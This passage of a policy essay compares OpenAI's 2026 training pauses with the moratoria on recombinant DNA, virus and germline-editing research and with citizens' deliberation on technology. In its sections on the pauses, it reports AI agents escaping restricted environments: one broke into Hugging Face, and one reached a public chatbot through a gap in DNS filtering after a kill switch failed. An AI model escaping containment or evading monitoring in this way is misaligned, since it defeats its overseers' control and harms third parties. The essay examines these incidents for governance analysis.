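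The proposals address the accord's main weaknesses. Evaluators inside the company could see decisions that never reach the public, and the power to block training would give their findings some force. Much would still depend on who hired the evaluators and whether the government had enough experts to question what developers told it. For example, the FAA could have kept the 737 MAX on the ground, but it did not know enough to do so.

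OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls on governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release and to support independent assessments. Developers have reasons besides public spirit to want such rules, because a law would bind rivals that might otherwise gain from their restraint.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluators that smaller competitors cannot, and companies that help to write a safety test may favour tests they already pass. But Amodei aimed his proposals at frontier laboratories, including his own, and legislators could exempt smaller developers, as California did. The charge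 also applies at least as well to the accord, under which companies hire their own auditors and avoid federal rules. Whichever system the country adopts, a better defence against capture would be to stop companies from choosing their own inspectors.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to quit. Boeing's history gives his advice some support. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged his superiors to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but they kept the line running. Although Pierson was worried about manufacturing, not the software that caused the crashes, his case shows how little a concerned insider may achieve without the authority to stop work.

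Yet self-regulation depends on a developer's most cautious employees. If they leave, the developer may have fewer people who recognise a warning, and outsiders may have fewer who will tell them about it. Their departure would do more good if they joined an auditor or regulator that could give them access to the models. INPO faced the same shortage of experts and dealt with it by matching industry pay for its inspectors.

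## What a moratorium achieves

A moratorium halts a defined kind of work until stated conditions are met. OpenAI halted some of its own training twice in 2026, which might suggest that a developer will stop when it should. Supporters of such halts often cite the molecular biologists who stopped some of their own experiments in 1974 and resumed them under rules they had largely written themselves.

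### What a halt is for

Moratoria differ in who imposes them, what they cover, what ends them and who can check that the work has stopped. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares two restrictions on biology from 1975. Individual scientists organised the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA in February, and states agreed the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March. The treaty was legally binding but had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

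People also want different things from a halt. It can prevent harm while it lasts and give researchers time to build safeguards or find out how dangerous the work is. An expensive halt can show good faith. A halt can also keep the decision in experts' hands by persuading legislators that they need not step in. Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the call for the 1974 halt, later wrote that scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in Guttinger, 2017, *Trust in Science*).

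If a developer secretly stops training its best model for a month, the model can do no damage in training that month, and the engineers have time to repair its test environment. But the pause cannot raise public trust or delay regulation, because no outsider knows about it. A developer that announced a pause but secretly kept training might raise trust and delay regulation without preventing damage or giving its engineers time for repairs.

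Secrecy also changes what a pause says about the developer's motives. Let *S* be the value that the developer places on the extra safety, *R* the benefit to its reputation and *C* the cost of stopping. It will pause if

*S* + *R* > *C*.

Suppose the cost of a pause to a developer is 10 and the benefit to its reputation, *R*, is 8. A developer that values the extra safety at only 3 will pause if people are watching, because the benefits total 11. If nobody is watching, *R* is zero, and the developer will pause only if it values the extra safety at more than 10. A secret pause that later comes to light is therefore better evidence of concern for safety than one announced at the start, provided the developer did not expect anyone to find out.

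### The recombinant DNA halt

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In the early 1970s Berg, at Stanford, joined genes from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, to DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, worried about what would happen to laboratory workers if tumour genes got into living *E. coli*. Berg could not be sure his staff were safe, so he put off further work. He also knew that many biochemists thought of viruses as chemical reagents and were not used to microbiologists' precautions, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

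By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and it worked there. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

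- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

The signers advised caution with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it. The halt would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new DNA from spreading. The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that Cohen and Boyer signed too, although they were not on the planning committee and had as much to lose as anyone.

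Many scientists protested the moratorium, but apparently they all complied. Nobody inspected their laboratories. But the technique was new, so few groups could have done the experiments, and anyone who broke the moratorium would probably have struggled to publish the results.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. Not everyone agreed, but the meeting concluded that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with precautions that matched the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of physical containment. For minimal risk, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. For high risk, they needed airlocks, exit showers and equipment to incinerate the exhaust air from safety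 cabinets.

Biological containment was the newer idea, and Berg and colleagues thought it would be the most effective way to limit the spread of recombinant DNA. Researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, along with DNA carriers that could not move into other organisms. They had to test these barriers rigorously before relying on them. Some experiments remained off-limits even with these barriers, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins.

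The NIH turned these proposals into guidelines in July 1976. It graded physical containment from P1 to P4 and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. EK2 required bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required confirming this by feeding the bacteria to animals. The NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules, but this did not bind private companies that took no NIH money. Legislators proposed several laws, but none passed. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, briefly imposed its own halt. The NIH relaxed the rules over the next few years as evidence accumulated that the danger was small.

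*Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The halt therefore probably prevented little harm, though nobody could have known that in 1974. But it gave scientists time to agree on rules and to realise that they could build weakened bacteria for the experiments. It also kept the decision largely with scientists, which some critics have objected to ever since.

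The first benefit Berg claimed for the halt was that "we gained the public's trust". He attributed this to the scientists raising the alarm themselves, even though it set back their own work, and letting reporters watch them argue. His claim is plausible, but he was judging his own achievement and cited no survey. In the General Social Survey, confidence in scientists rose and fell in the mid-1970s without a clear trend. Berg doubted that the same approach would work in disputes involving economic self-interest or deep moral disagreement, and the dispute over AI involves both.

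### Guttinger's argument about containment

Stephan Guttinger, a philosopher of biology, thinks the recombinant DNA halt worked because scientists could separate research from use. He compares it to the ban on personal electronic devices during take-off and landing, which airlines imposed in case the signals interfered with the aircraft. Manufacturers could test for interference on the ground in empty planes, and the ban eventually ended. If they had needed full flights for the tests, the research would have created the danger the ban was meant to prevent.

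With recombinant DNA, scientists needed containment to get the equivalent of an empty plane. Guttinger gives two conditions for this strategy to work:

1. The containment keeps the new organisms away from people and the environment.
2. Researchers can do the experiments inside it that would show how dangerous the organisms are.

He thinks the Asilomar scientists met the first condition, at least in principle. He leaves the second open because some scientists still dispute whether the experiments so far have shown that genetically modified organisms are safe.

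Scientists tried the same strategy in 2015 with CRISPR–Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. They were most worried about germline editing, which makes changes to eggs, sperm or embryos that later generations can inherit. They called for a halt to its clinical use but wanted laboratory research to continue. An embryo cannot survive outside a laboratory unless someone implants it, so a ban on implantation seemed to be enough containment.

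Guttinger accepts that researchers can use contained embryos to check whether the editing tool cuts DNA in the wrong place, because such errors happen soon after they inject it. But even a perfectly placed edit might harm the person years later, since one stretch of DNA can do several jobs at different ages. To discover that, researchers would have to implant the embryo and follow the child into adulthood. They could throw away as many failed bacteria as they liked, but in this test the subject is also the one they are trying to protect.

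Scientists could learn more from animals, or from human embryos older than the usual limit of 14 days. Guttinger replies that regulators still require human trials for new medicines, however well they worked in mice, and that an embryo a few weeks old reveals little about middle age. He concludes that the 2015 halt was less safe than its supporters suggested and therefore less able to earn trust.

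Guttinger seems right about the limits of the research, but a ban on implantation still prevents harm for as long as people obey it. The difficulty comes when someone wants to lift it. Research can reduce the uncertainty, but eventually somebody must decide whether to expose a child to the remaining risk. Doctors and parents have made such decisions before, including for the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. There is also a moral case for going ahead. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* quotes Fletcher and Anderson, who justify germline therapy by the duty to relieve and prevent suffering. But molecular biologists have no special authority on that moral question, so Guttinger's argument is strongest against using a halt to keep the decision with experts.

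### The pauses in virus research

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. More than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died. American biosecurity advisers asked two journals to leave out details of the experiments. Thirty-nine flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 on trying to make the virus more transmissible, though they would continue other work on it.

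During the year-long pause, the advisers changed their minds, the journals published both papers in full, and the US government introduced closer review of such research. The researchers ended the pause themselves in January 2013, but told colleagues in countries that had not settled their rules, including the United States, to wait. They had stopped only after they had created the viruses and other people had become alarmed. Berg thought people believed his group mainly because it had spoken up before anyone else did.

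The government imposed the next halt. In 2014 American federal laboratories had a series of accidents, one of which may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The halt initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten. It ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a new review for risky proposals. The department kept the reviewers' names and reasoning secret. The public learned from *Science* magazine in 2019 that the department had allowed work by Fouchier and Kawaoka to resume.

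The scope of the funding pause caused a much larger dispute after Covid-19 appeared. In 2016 the NIH had decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus experiments it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The viruses in those experiments were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have become it, but critics argued that the NIH had interpreted its own rule too narrowly. When a halt applies to experiments based on what they are likely to produce, its scope depends heavily on who makes that prediction.

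In May 2025, more than 13 years after the flu researchers first stopped their work, President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until the government replaced its existing policy. Researchers who broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. Officials again had to work out which experiments were too dangerous, and they missed the order's 120-day deadline for the new policy.

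Nobody seems to have surveyed trust in virologists before and after any of these pauses. The halts of 2012 and 2014 led to more review, but the secrecy of the 2017 system gave outsiders little reason to trust it.

### Heritable genome editing and He Jiankui

The scientists who called for a halt to germline editing in 2015 knew that a Chinese team was about to publish the first experiments on human embryos, according to *Emerging ethical perspectives*. The team had used embryos that could not develop into babies. Berg and David Baltimore, both veterans of Asilomar, were among those calling for the halt. That December, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead without better evidence of safety and broad agreement in society. By 2017, a panel of the American national academies thought clinical trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions.

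In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He presented the work at a second summit, in Hong Kong, which more than 500 people attended, according to the review *Various Aspects of a Gene Editing System*. A Chinese court later found that his team had forged ethics documents. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy but had not publicly raised concerns.

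He Jiankui had broken the ban on implantation, which Guttinger had described a year earlier as a form of containment. Unlike an airlock or a weakened bacterium, which gives some protection even when a researcher is careless, a ban gives none if a single team with access to a fertility clinic ignores it. In this case, the people who might have noticed kept quiet.

The court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021. In 2019, Berg joined the geneticist Eric Lander and others in asking governments to commit to a worldwide moratorium of perhaps five years. Baltimore and Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, did not sign. They opposed editing babies at that stage but did not think a formal moratorium was the best way to prevent it. The organisers of a third summit, in 2023, still considered heritable editing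 unacceptable for the time being.

In May 2025 three international bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year start-ups including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced plans to study how to edit embryos safely. These companies may stay within the law, but investors now have a stake in when the moratorium ends. Berg thought this kind of self-interest would defeat another Asilomar.

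In mid-2018, Pew found that 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. In an AP-NORC poll a few weeks after He Jiankui's announcement, 71% favoured editing embryos to prevent an incurable or fatal inherited disease. The questions are too different for a strict comparison, and neither poll shows whether the scandal damaged trust in geneticists, because both asked about the technology rather than the scientists.

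### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The signers gave germline editing and risky virus research as examples of work that society had paused before. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if developers refused.

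The letter did not bring about a moratorium, though it may have made people more worried about AI. No leading developer stopped, and no government made them stop. Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, that year. Few of the signers could have stopped such a training run themselves, whereas Berg, Cohen and Boyer could have done the experiments that they asked colleagues to give up.

### The dates and scope of OpenAI's two pauses

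Reports disagree about when OpenAI first paused. AsiaOne dated the pause to July, after the Hugging Face break-in. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), published on 18 August, described the pause as still to come. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, describes several halts that covered different work, which explains most of the disagreement.

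| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| July, immediately after the break-in | Running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Some work, fairly soon, under tighter controls |
| Two weeks, apparently over by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Other research |
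| Still in force on 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools | ChatGPT and the service for outside software developers |

"OpenAI's first pause" usually refers to the company's two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for the results. OpenAI did not give a start date, but it wrote about the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the two weeks were over by then, they began no later than 4 August.

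That date matters because there are two explanations for the pause. OpenAI's safety framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI first concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached that level on 7 August, when it also slowed the model's release. That conclusion came too late to have started the pause, though the commitment may still have influenced it, since OpenAI could have had early test results. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September, it decided that Astra had reached the Critical level and set out in *Path to Astra* the protections the model would need for release.

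The second pause began on 20 September, according to OpenAI's November account. It is also easy to misdate, because OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing its agents' behaviour on government websites. On 20 September, an agent in training that had been given an information search escaped its restricted environment. It could not reach a search engine directly, so it contacted a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to this escape and adds that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

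For five days, OpenAI had stopped its most important training without the public knowing, which is fairly close to the secret pause in the thought experiment. This pause is better evidence of willingness to stop than the shutdown after the Hugging Face break-in, because the company's own alarm prompted it and no victim was about to go public. The evidence is still imperfect, because journalists and state officials were already investigating OpenAI, and it must have expected news of another escape to get out.

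### The conditions for restarting

In August OpenAI said it would keep its largest run on hold while it did smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather more evidence that the model was aligned. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. AsiaOne reported that in September OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the company to judge for itself when that condition was met. Berg's group had been almost as vague in 1974, but a large meeting with reporters present decided when that halt should end, and a government agency then wrote the detailed rules.

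OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Three days earlier, it had proposed requiring safety documents before runs of this kind, but it was still working on a framework for them. Its decision to abandon the run in which the agent had escaped was costly and is easier to assess. The company planned to start a new run with more alignment training, although the old run already penalised such escapes.

The August pause seems to have led to some improvements. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to its more capable models. It also told staff that, after one of the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, when the staff on call let the tests continue after an alert.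 OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

The September escape was an early test of these changes. OpenAI said the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, whereas in the spring agents had used the German wiki for months. But the environment leaked again and the means of stopping the model failed, so OpenAI had apparently improved detection more than containment. It might have built the monitoring without pausing, but engineers would then have been adding safeguards to systems while the models were still working in them.

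### Whether developers can contain a model while they study it

OpenAI's record on Guttinger's first condition is poor, since its agents got out of restricted environments in the spring, in July and in September. The Asilomar scientists wanted riskier experiments to have stronger physical and biological barriers. Training a model to refuse harmful actions is roughly equivalent to weakening a bacterium, because both offer some protection if containment fails. In the hacking tests that led to the break-in, the models were "operating with reduced safeguards", as OpenAI later put it, so the company was relying mainly on the restricted environment. Reducing safeguards is normal in such tests, but it weakened one barrier in the experiment that most needed both.

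Sealed tests meet the second condition only in part. They can show whether a model can find security flaws, but they are much less useful for learning what thousands of agents will do on the open internet, where the agents may find sites that no test designer would have thought to include, such as a forgotten German wiki. Developers can build imitation websites, just as geneticists can use mice, but a model may behave differently in the real world. To that extent Guttinger's argument applies to AI, and developers cannot use a pause to prove that a model is safe to release.

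Unlike geneticists, AI developers can release a model to a few customers, watch what happens and withdraw it. OpenAI and Anthropic both give selected partners early access to some models, according to Axios. Withdrawal is possible only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights, other people can keep copies for good, and the release is nearly as hard to reverse as the birth of a gene-edited child.

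### Rivals

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Axios described the companies themselves as joining forces to sign it, but the signatories were employees, who cannot commit their employers to restraint.

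Like Berg's group, the signers raised the alarm about their own work, but they did not offer to stop it. They also wanted governments to help manage the pace, whereas many biologists in the 1970s had hoped to keep governments out. The signers were probably responding to competition, since a developer that stops alone may fall behind a less careful one.

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its control over them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic used a 186-page risk report to support its August claim that it had no need to pause. Yet Anthropic stopped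 some non-essential training after finding that its models had escaped during outside tests, according to the Chinese news site Qianlong. Anthropic and OpenAI may have disagreed less in practice than in public.

The argument about rivals is persuasive for only some dangers. If the worry is that somebody will eventually build a system that nobody can control, a pause by one careful company may only change who builds it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and stopping them would have protected Hugging Face whatever Google or a Chinese developer was doing. A pause of a week or two to repair a leaking test environment is also unlikely to decide a race that has gone on for years.

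Sam Altman said the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", ABC News reported. OpenAI has since called for joint action by developers, with governments changing their incentives and helping with monitoring. It also wants countries to agree on how to decide when development should slow or stop. President Trump agreed in September to share information about AI dangers with China, but then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Legislation like the plan Dario Amodei proposed in November would bind a developer's American rivals but not its Chinese ones.

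### Publicity and proof

Sceptics can also see the pauses as advertising, much as John Thickstun saw OpenAI's dramatic language in July. The Next Web notes that Anthropic was heading for a stock market listing too. Most Americans already wanted AI development to slow down, so a pause was likely to be popular. OpenAI replies that its new security rules caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not published a figure for the delays that would let outsiders check this claim.

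This suspicion is more convincing about August than September. In August OpenAI could present itself as more cautious than Anthropic, and Axios treated the pause as a contest in which OpenAI had backed down first. In September it had to admit that another agent had escaped and that its kill switch had not worked, which is bad publicity for a company that wants businesses to give its agents access to their computers. In any case, a developer can care about safety and also want credit for it, so *S* and *R* in the earlier inequality can both be large, and the public cannot tell them apart just by watching the developer stop.

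Verifying a pause is the harder problem. Outsiders know about both pauses almost entirely from OpenAI's own statements. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, so in principle they should be harder to hide than a flask of bacteria. But ChatGPT kept running throughout, and a data centre serving customers may look much the same from outside as one training a model. A halt to one type of training on some models is especially hard to check, because the developer can move the chips to work it still allows.

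In the 1970s the NIH could at least ask what it was funding. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an inspector who could check the records of what each group of chips was doing, confirm that a run had stopped, and report if it restarted early. The outside assessors whom OpenAI invited in November might be able to do some of this if their terms allow it, but they were not yet in place for either pause.

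## What public deliberation achieves

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause its training in 2026 and when it had enough evidence to restart. Public deliberation would give other people a part in such decisions. It is organised discussion in which ordinary people learn about a question, hear several sides and reach a considered view. The usual form is a mini-public, a small group chosen by lot to mirror the population, which makes recommendations. Mini-publics include citizens' juries, with perhaps two dozen members, and citizens' assemblies, with up to several hundred.

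Lay people have given sensible advice on difficult technical questions, but governments often follow only part of it. Developers have run the largest public deliberation exercises on AI and chosen the questions themselves. No exercise seems to have examined a safety failure.

### Deliberation, polling and publicity

An opinion poll records what people think when they answer, even if they have never considered the question. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that polls give only broad indicators of how the public may judge different proposals for regulating AI. Anyone can comment in a consultation, so it mostly attracts people who already care, and they don't have to listen to anyone who disagrees. In deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to question experts and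 talk in small groups, and then survey them again.

A developer that wanted to persuade people its safeguards were adequate could hire the same room, experts and facilitators as a citizens' jury. This would be public relations, because the developer would have chosen the conclusion in advance. One practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether participants could reach a conclusion the organiser would dislike, and whether the organiser has said what it would do if they did.

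People hope that deliberation will produce better decisions, legitimate decisions and more trust. Decisions may improve because lay people notice something the experts missed. A decision is legitimate if the people who must live with it, including those who wanted something else, have good reason to accept it. An exercise can achieve one of these aims without the others. A jury might give bad advice through a procedure that everyone considers fair, or a well-publicised assembly might raise trust in a developer that ignores all of the assembly's recommendations. Trust alone is therefore a poor aim for the organiser, for the reasons O'Neill gave.

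### Kitcher's well-ordered science

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that scientists and their funders set research priorities together and tend to neglect people with less money and influence. He called science well-ordered if its priorities match those that representatives of every viewpoint would choose through deliberation, after scientists had taught them what they needed to know. Nobody could hold such a deliberation, but Kitcher meant it as a standard for judging real decisions. Critics replied that a standard is of little use if nobody can find out what the imaginary deliberators would say.

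In *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), Kitcher extended the ideal, partly to restore trust in science, which he thought had declined. The imaginary deliberators would also help decide who may contribute to public knowledge, how strong the evidence for a claim must be, and how society should use the results. He also required transparency, meaning that everyone should be able to recognise and accept the methods scientists use to certify a claim.

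He also suggested a practical approximation based on deliberative polling. Experts explain a scientific consensus to a representative group of citizens, critics challenge it, and the experts reply. The citizens keep asking questions until they have resolved their doubts, and endorse the consensus only if they are unanimous. They then go home and act as witnesses for everyone else.

Irzık and Kurtulmus share Kitcher's aim but think he asks too much. Nobody can recognise all the methods scientists use, as Kitcher admits, so if warranted trust required this, nobody could have it. Some citizens, though probably not all, could master the evidence on a fairly simple question in days or weeks, but perhaps not on climate change. Those who did could hardly teach millions of others what took them weeks to learn.

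Their solution is for the citizens to judge the researchers as well as the research, using criteria like Elizabeth Anderson's. People outside the group can use the same criteria. They can also reason that they would probably have reached the same conclusion if they had sat through the same sessions, which gives them a reason to accept it without knowing the science.

Kitcher also assumes that citizens will trust the experts who teach them, although low trust was the problem he set out to solve. Irzık and Kurtulmus would choose teachers without conflicts of interest and expect them to learn from the citizens too, because one-way teaching "smacks of indoctrination". They would also draw the experts from many social groups. They cite a study in which Black patients were more likely to act on medical advice from Black doctors, especially if the patients mistrusted the medical system. They warn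 that diversity achieves little without influence, and give the example of the Tuskegee study, where some Black medical professionals worked but had almost no power over the research.

Suitable teachers would be hard to find for a panel on AI, because the people who know most about an unreleased model work for its developer. But the panel would not always need to know much about the model. Citizens who don't understand how models are trained could still decide how likely danger must be before a developer stops a test. A developer that adopted their threshold would have done much of what enhanced trust requires.

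### Who chose the questions at Asilomar

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and democracy at Harvard, and two colleagues wrote *CRISPR Democracy* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2015) in response to plans for a gene-editing summit modelled on the 1975 Asilomar meeting. The paper argues that the scientists at Asilomar had made the most important decision, which risks to discuss, before the public heard about it.

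The scientists at Asilomar asked how to keep altered organisms inside the laboratory. The agenda explicitly excluded biosecurity and ethics. They did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt they could not reliably assess it. Nobody from the developing world attended. Once the scientists defined the danger as escape from the laboratory, the public could accept or reject their containment rules but had no opening to ask who would own the technology or what it would do to farming. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

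Jasanoff and colleagues think the questions excluded at Asilomar came back later. They describe the long fight over genetically modified crops, in which protesters destroyed test plots and consumers boycotted the food, as citizens reopening those questions. They also point out that 35 years after Genentech first made insulin with recombinant DNA, some Americans still could not afford it. And they want it to remain possible to refuse a technology. When Germany's Ethics Council considered the genetic testing of embryos in 2011, 11 members wanted to prohibit it entirely, while 13 would have allowed it under strict conditions.

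The biologists could reply that they had stopped work because of a particular hazard and needed rules for it. If they had also tried to settle drug prices and world farming, they might have settled nothing. A broader agenda in 1975 probably would not have prevented a dispute that broke out two decades later, after food scares and trade quarrels. The criticism is much stronger against those who later cited Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern a technology, because the meeting dealt with only one of the questions the technology raised.

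OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2026, when it let outside investigators study its agents' behaviour but not its safeguards. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) makes the same complaint about the response to the year's incidents, which company executives and officials had settled largely in private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also creating the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Austin objects that a federal agency oversees the stockbrokers' organisation but not the AI companies' version.

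Jasanoff and colleagues do not think citizens' juries solve the problem. They say most are one-off events with a fixed agenda that rarely reach poor or marginal people. They prefer a repeated process, in which people return to the original questions as they gain experience of the technology. *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* is more hostile, arguing that mini-publics can end up serving the authorities that citizens should be asking for reasons. Both criticisms are useful warnings about developer-funded assemblies. But a process that never settles a question is of limited use to someone deciding whether a model may be released, and a good one-off exercise may be better than none.

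### Whether lay people have the knowledge and the time

A common reply to the democratic critics is that ordinary people do not understand the technology and would take too long to learn. This is plainly right about some decisions, since no jury could meet in the 30 minutes OpenAI now gives its staff to check a serious alert.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, answers by separating four tasks:

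- deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept
- diagnosing a technical incident
- choosing an emergency response
- reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly.

Xiyue writes in a blog post that assemblies suit the first and last tasks. Diagnosis needs specialists who can work quickly, sometimes with information that would be dangerous to share. Officials have to act in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits on their actions beforehand.

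This answers most of the objection about time. The objection about knowledge is harder to dismiss, because people reviewing a decision have to understand the diagnosis. If a jury examined OpenAI's decision of 27 June 2026 to let its hacking test run, someone would have to teach the jurors what the staff on call could reasonably have inferred from the agents' message board.

### The Cambridge review board

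In 1976 Harvard planned a new laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA experiments at P3, the second-highest level of physical containment. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald. After a local newspaper reported the dispute, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with Harvard for years, called public hearings. In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, and it later extended the halt. The city manager appointed a board of residents to advise on those experiments.

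The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor and a philosopher. None of them did recombinant DNA research. The city manager picked them, so they were not strictly a mini-public. They met for about 100 hours over roughly four months, questioned scientists on both sides, visited laboratories and staged a mock trial in which the experts argued against each other.

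In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the national guidelines, with extra safeguards. All P3 experiments would have to use the weakened bacteria that the guidelines required only for some. Laboratories would have to train staff, check the purity of their bacteria and monitor whether any survived outside the experiment. A city committee would oversee the work. The board wrote that such decisions "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". The council turned the recommendations into law the following month.

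This is good evidence that lay people can handle a technical dispute. The members understood the guidelines well enough to find places where they wanted more protection, and many scientists who had feared a ban found the result acceptable. The extra safeguards probably prevented little harm, since the danger turned out to be small. They also did not drive the industry away. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, though probably more because of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology than because of the city's rules. Nobody measured whether residents trusted the scientists more.

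The board had some unusual advantages. It had months to consider a single decision, and a halt was in force in the meantime. If it had said no, the laboratory might not have opened. But its task was to assess the risk to public health, and it wrote that the wider social and ethical questions lay beyond its remit. The city had new people judge mostly the same question that the scientists at Asilomar had considered.

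### Britain's GM Nation? debate

The British government tried something much larger in 2003, when it had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It had reason to worry about public trust. In 1996, after years of telling people that beef was safe, ministers had admitted that cattle with "mad cow disease" had probably infected people with a fatal brain disease. A few years later, supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products because customers did not want them.

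An advisory commission persuaded the government to pay for a national debate, GM Nation?, and let a board outside the ministries run it. The board began with nine workshops in which ordinary people discussed what mattered to them about GM crops, and it used their concerns to frame the debate. In this respect, GM Nation? answered the criticism of Asilomar better than the Cambridge board had.

The main debate lasted about six weeks in June and July 2003. Anyone could attend one of more than 600 meetings or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people returned the questionnaire. Because these participants might not be typical of the public, the organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue. This group met in small groups, spent two weeks learning more about it, and met again.

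The participants were mostly hostile. In the questionnaires, 54% never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain and 86% were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food. The board reported in September that people were uneasy about the technology, saw little reason to grow the crops soon, and mistrusted both the government and the large companies involved. It also found that attitudes hardened as people learned more. The 77 recruits did become more worried about some of the risks, though they were a small group.

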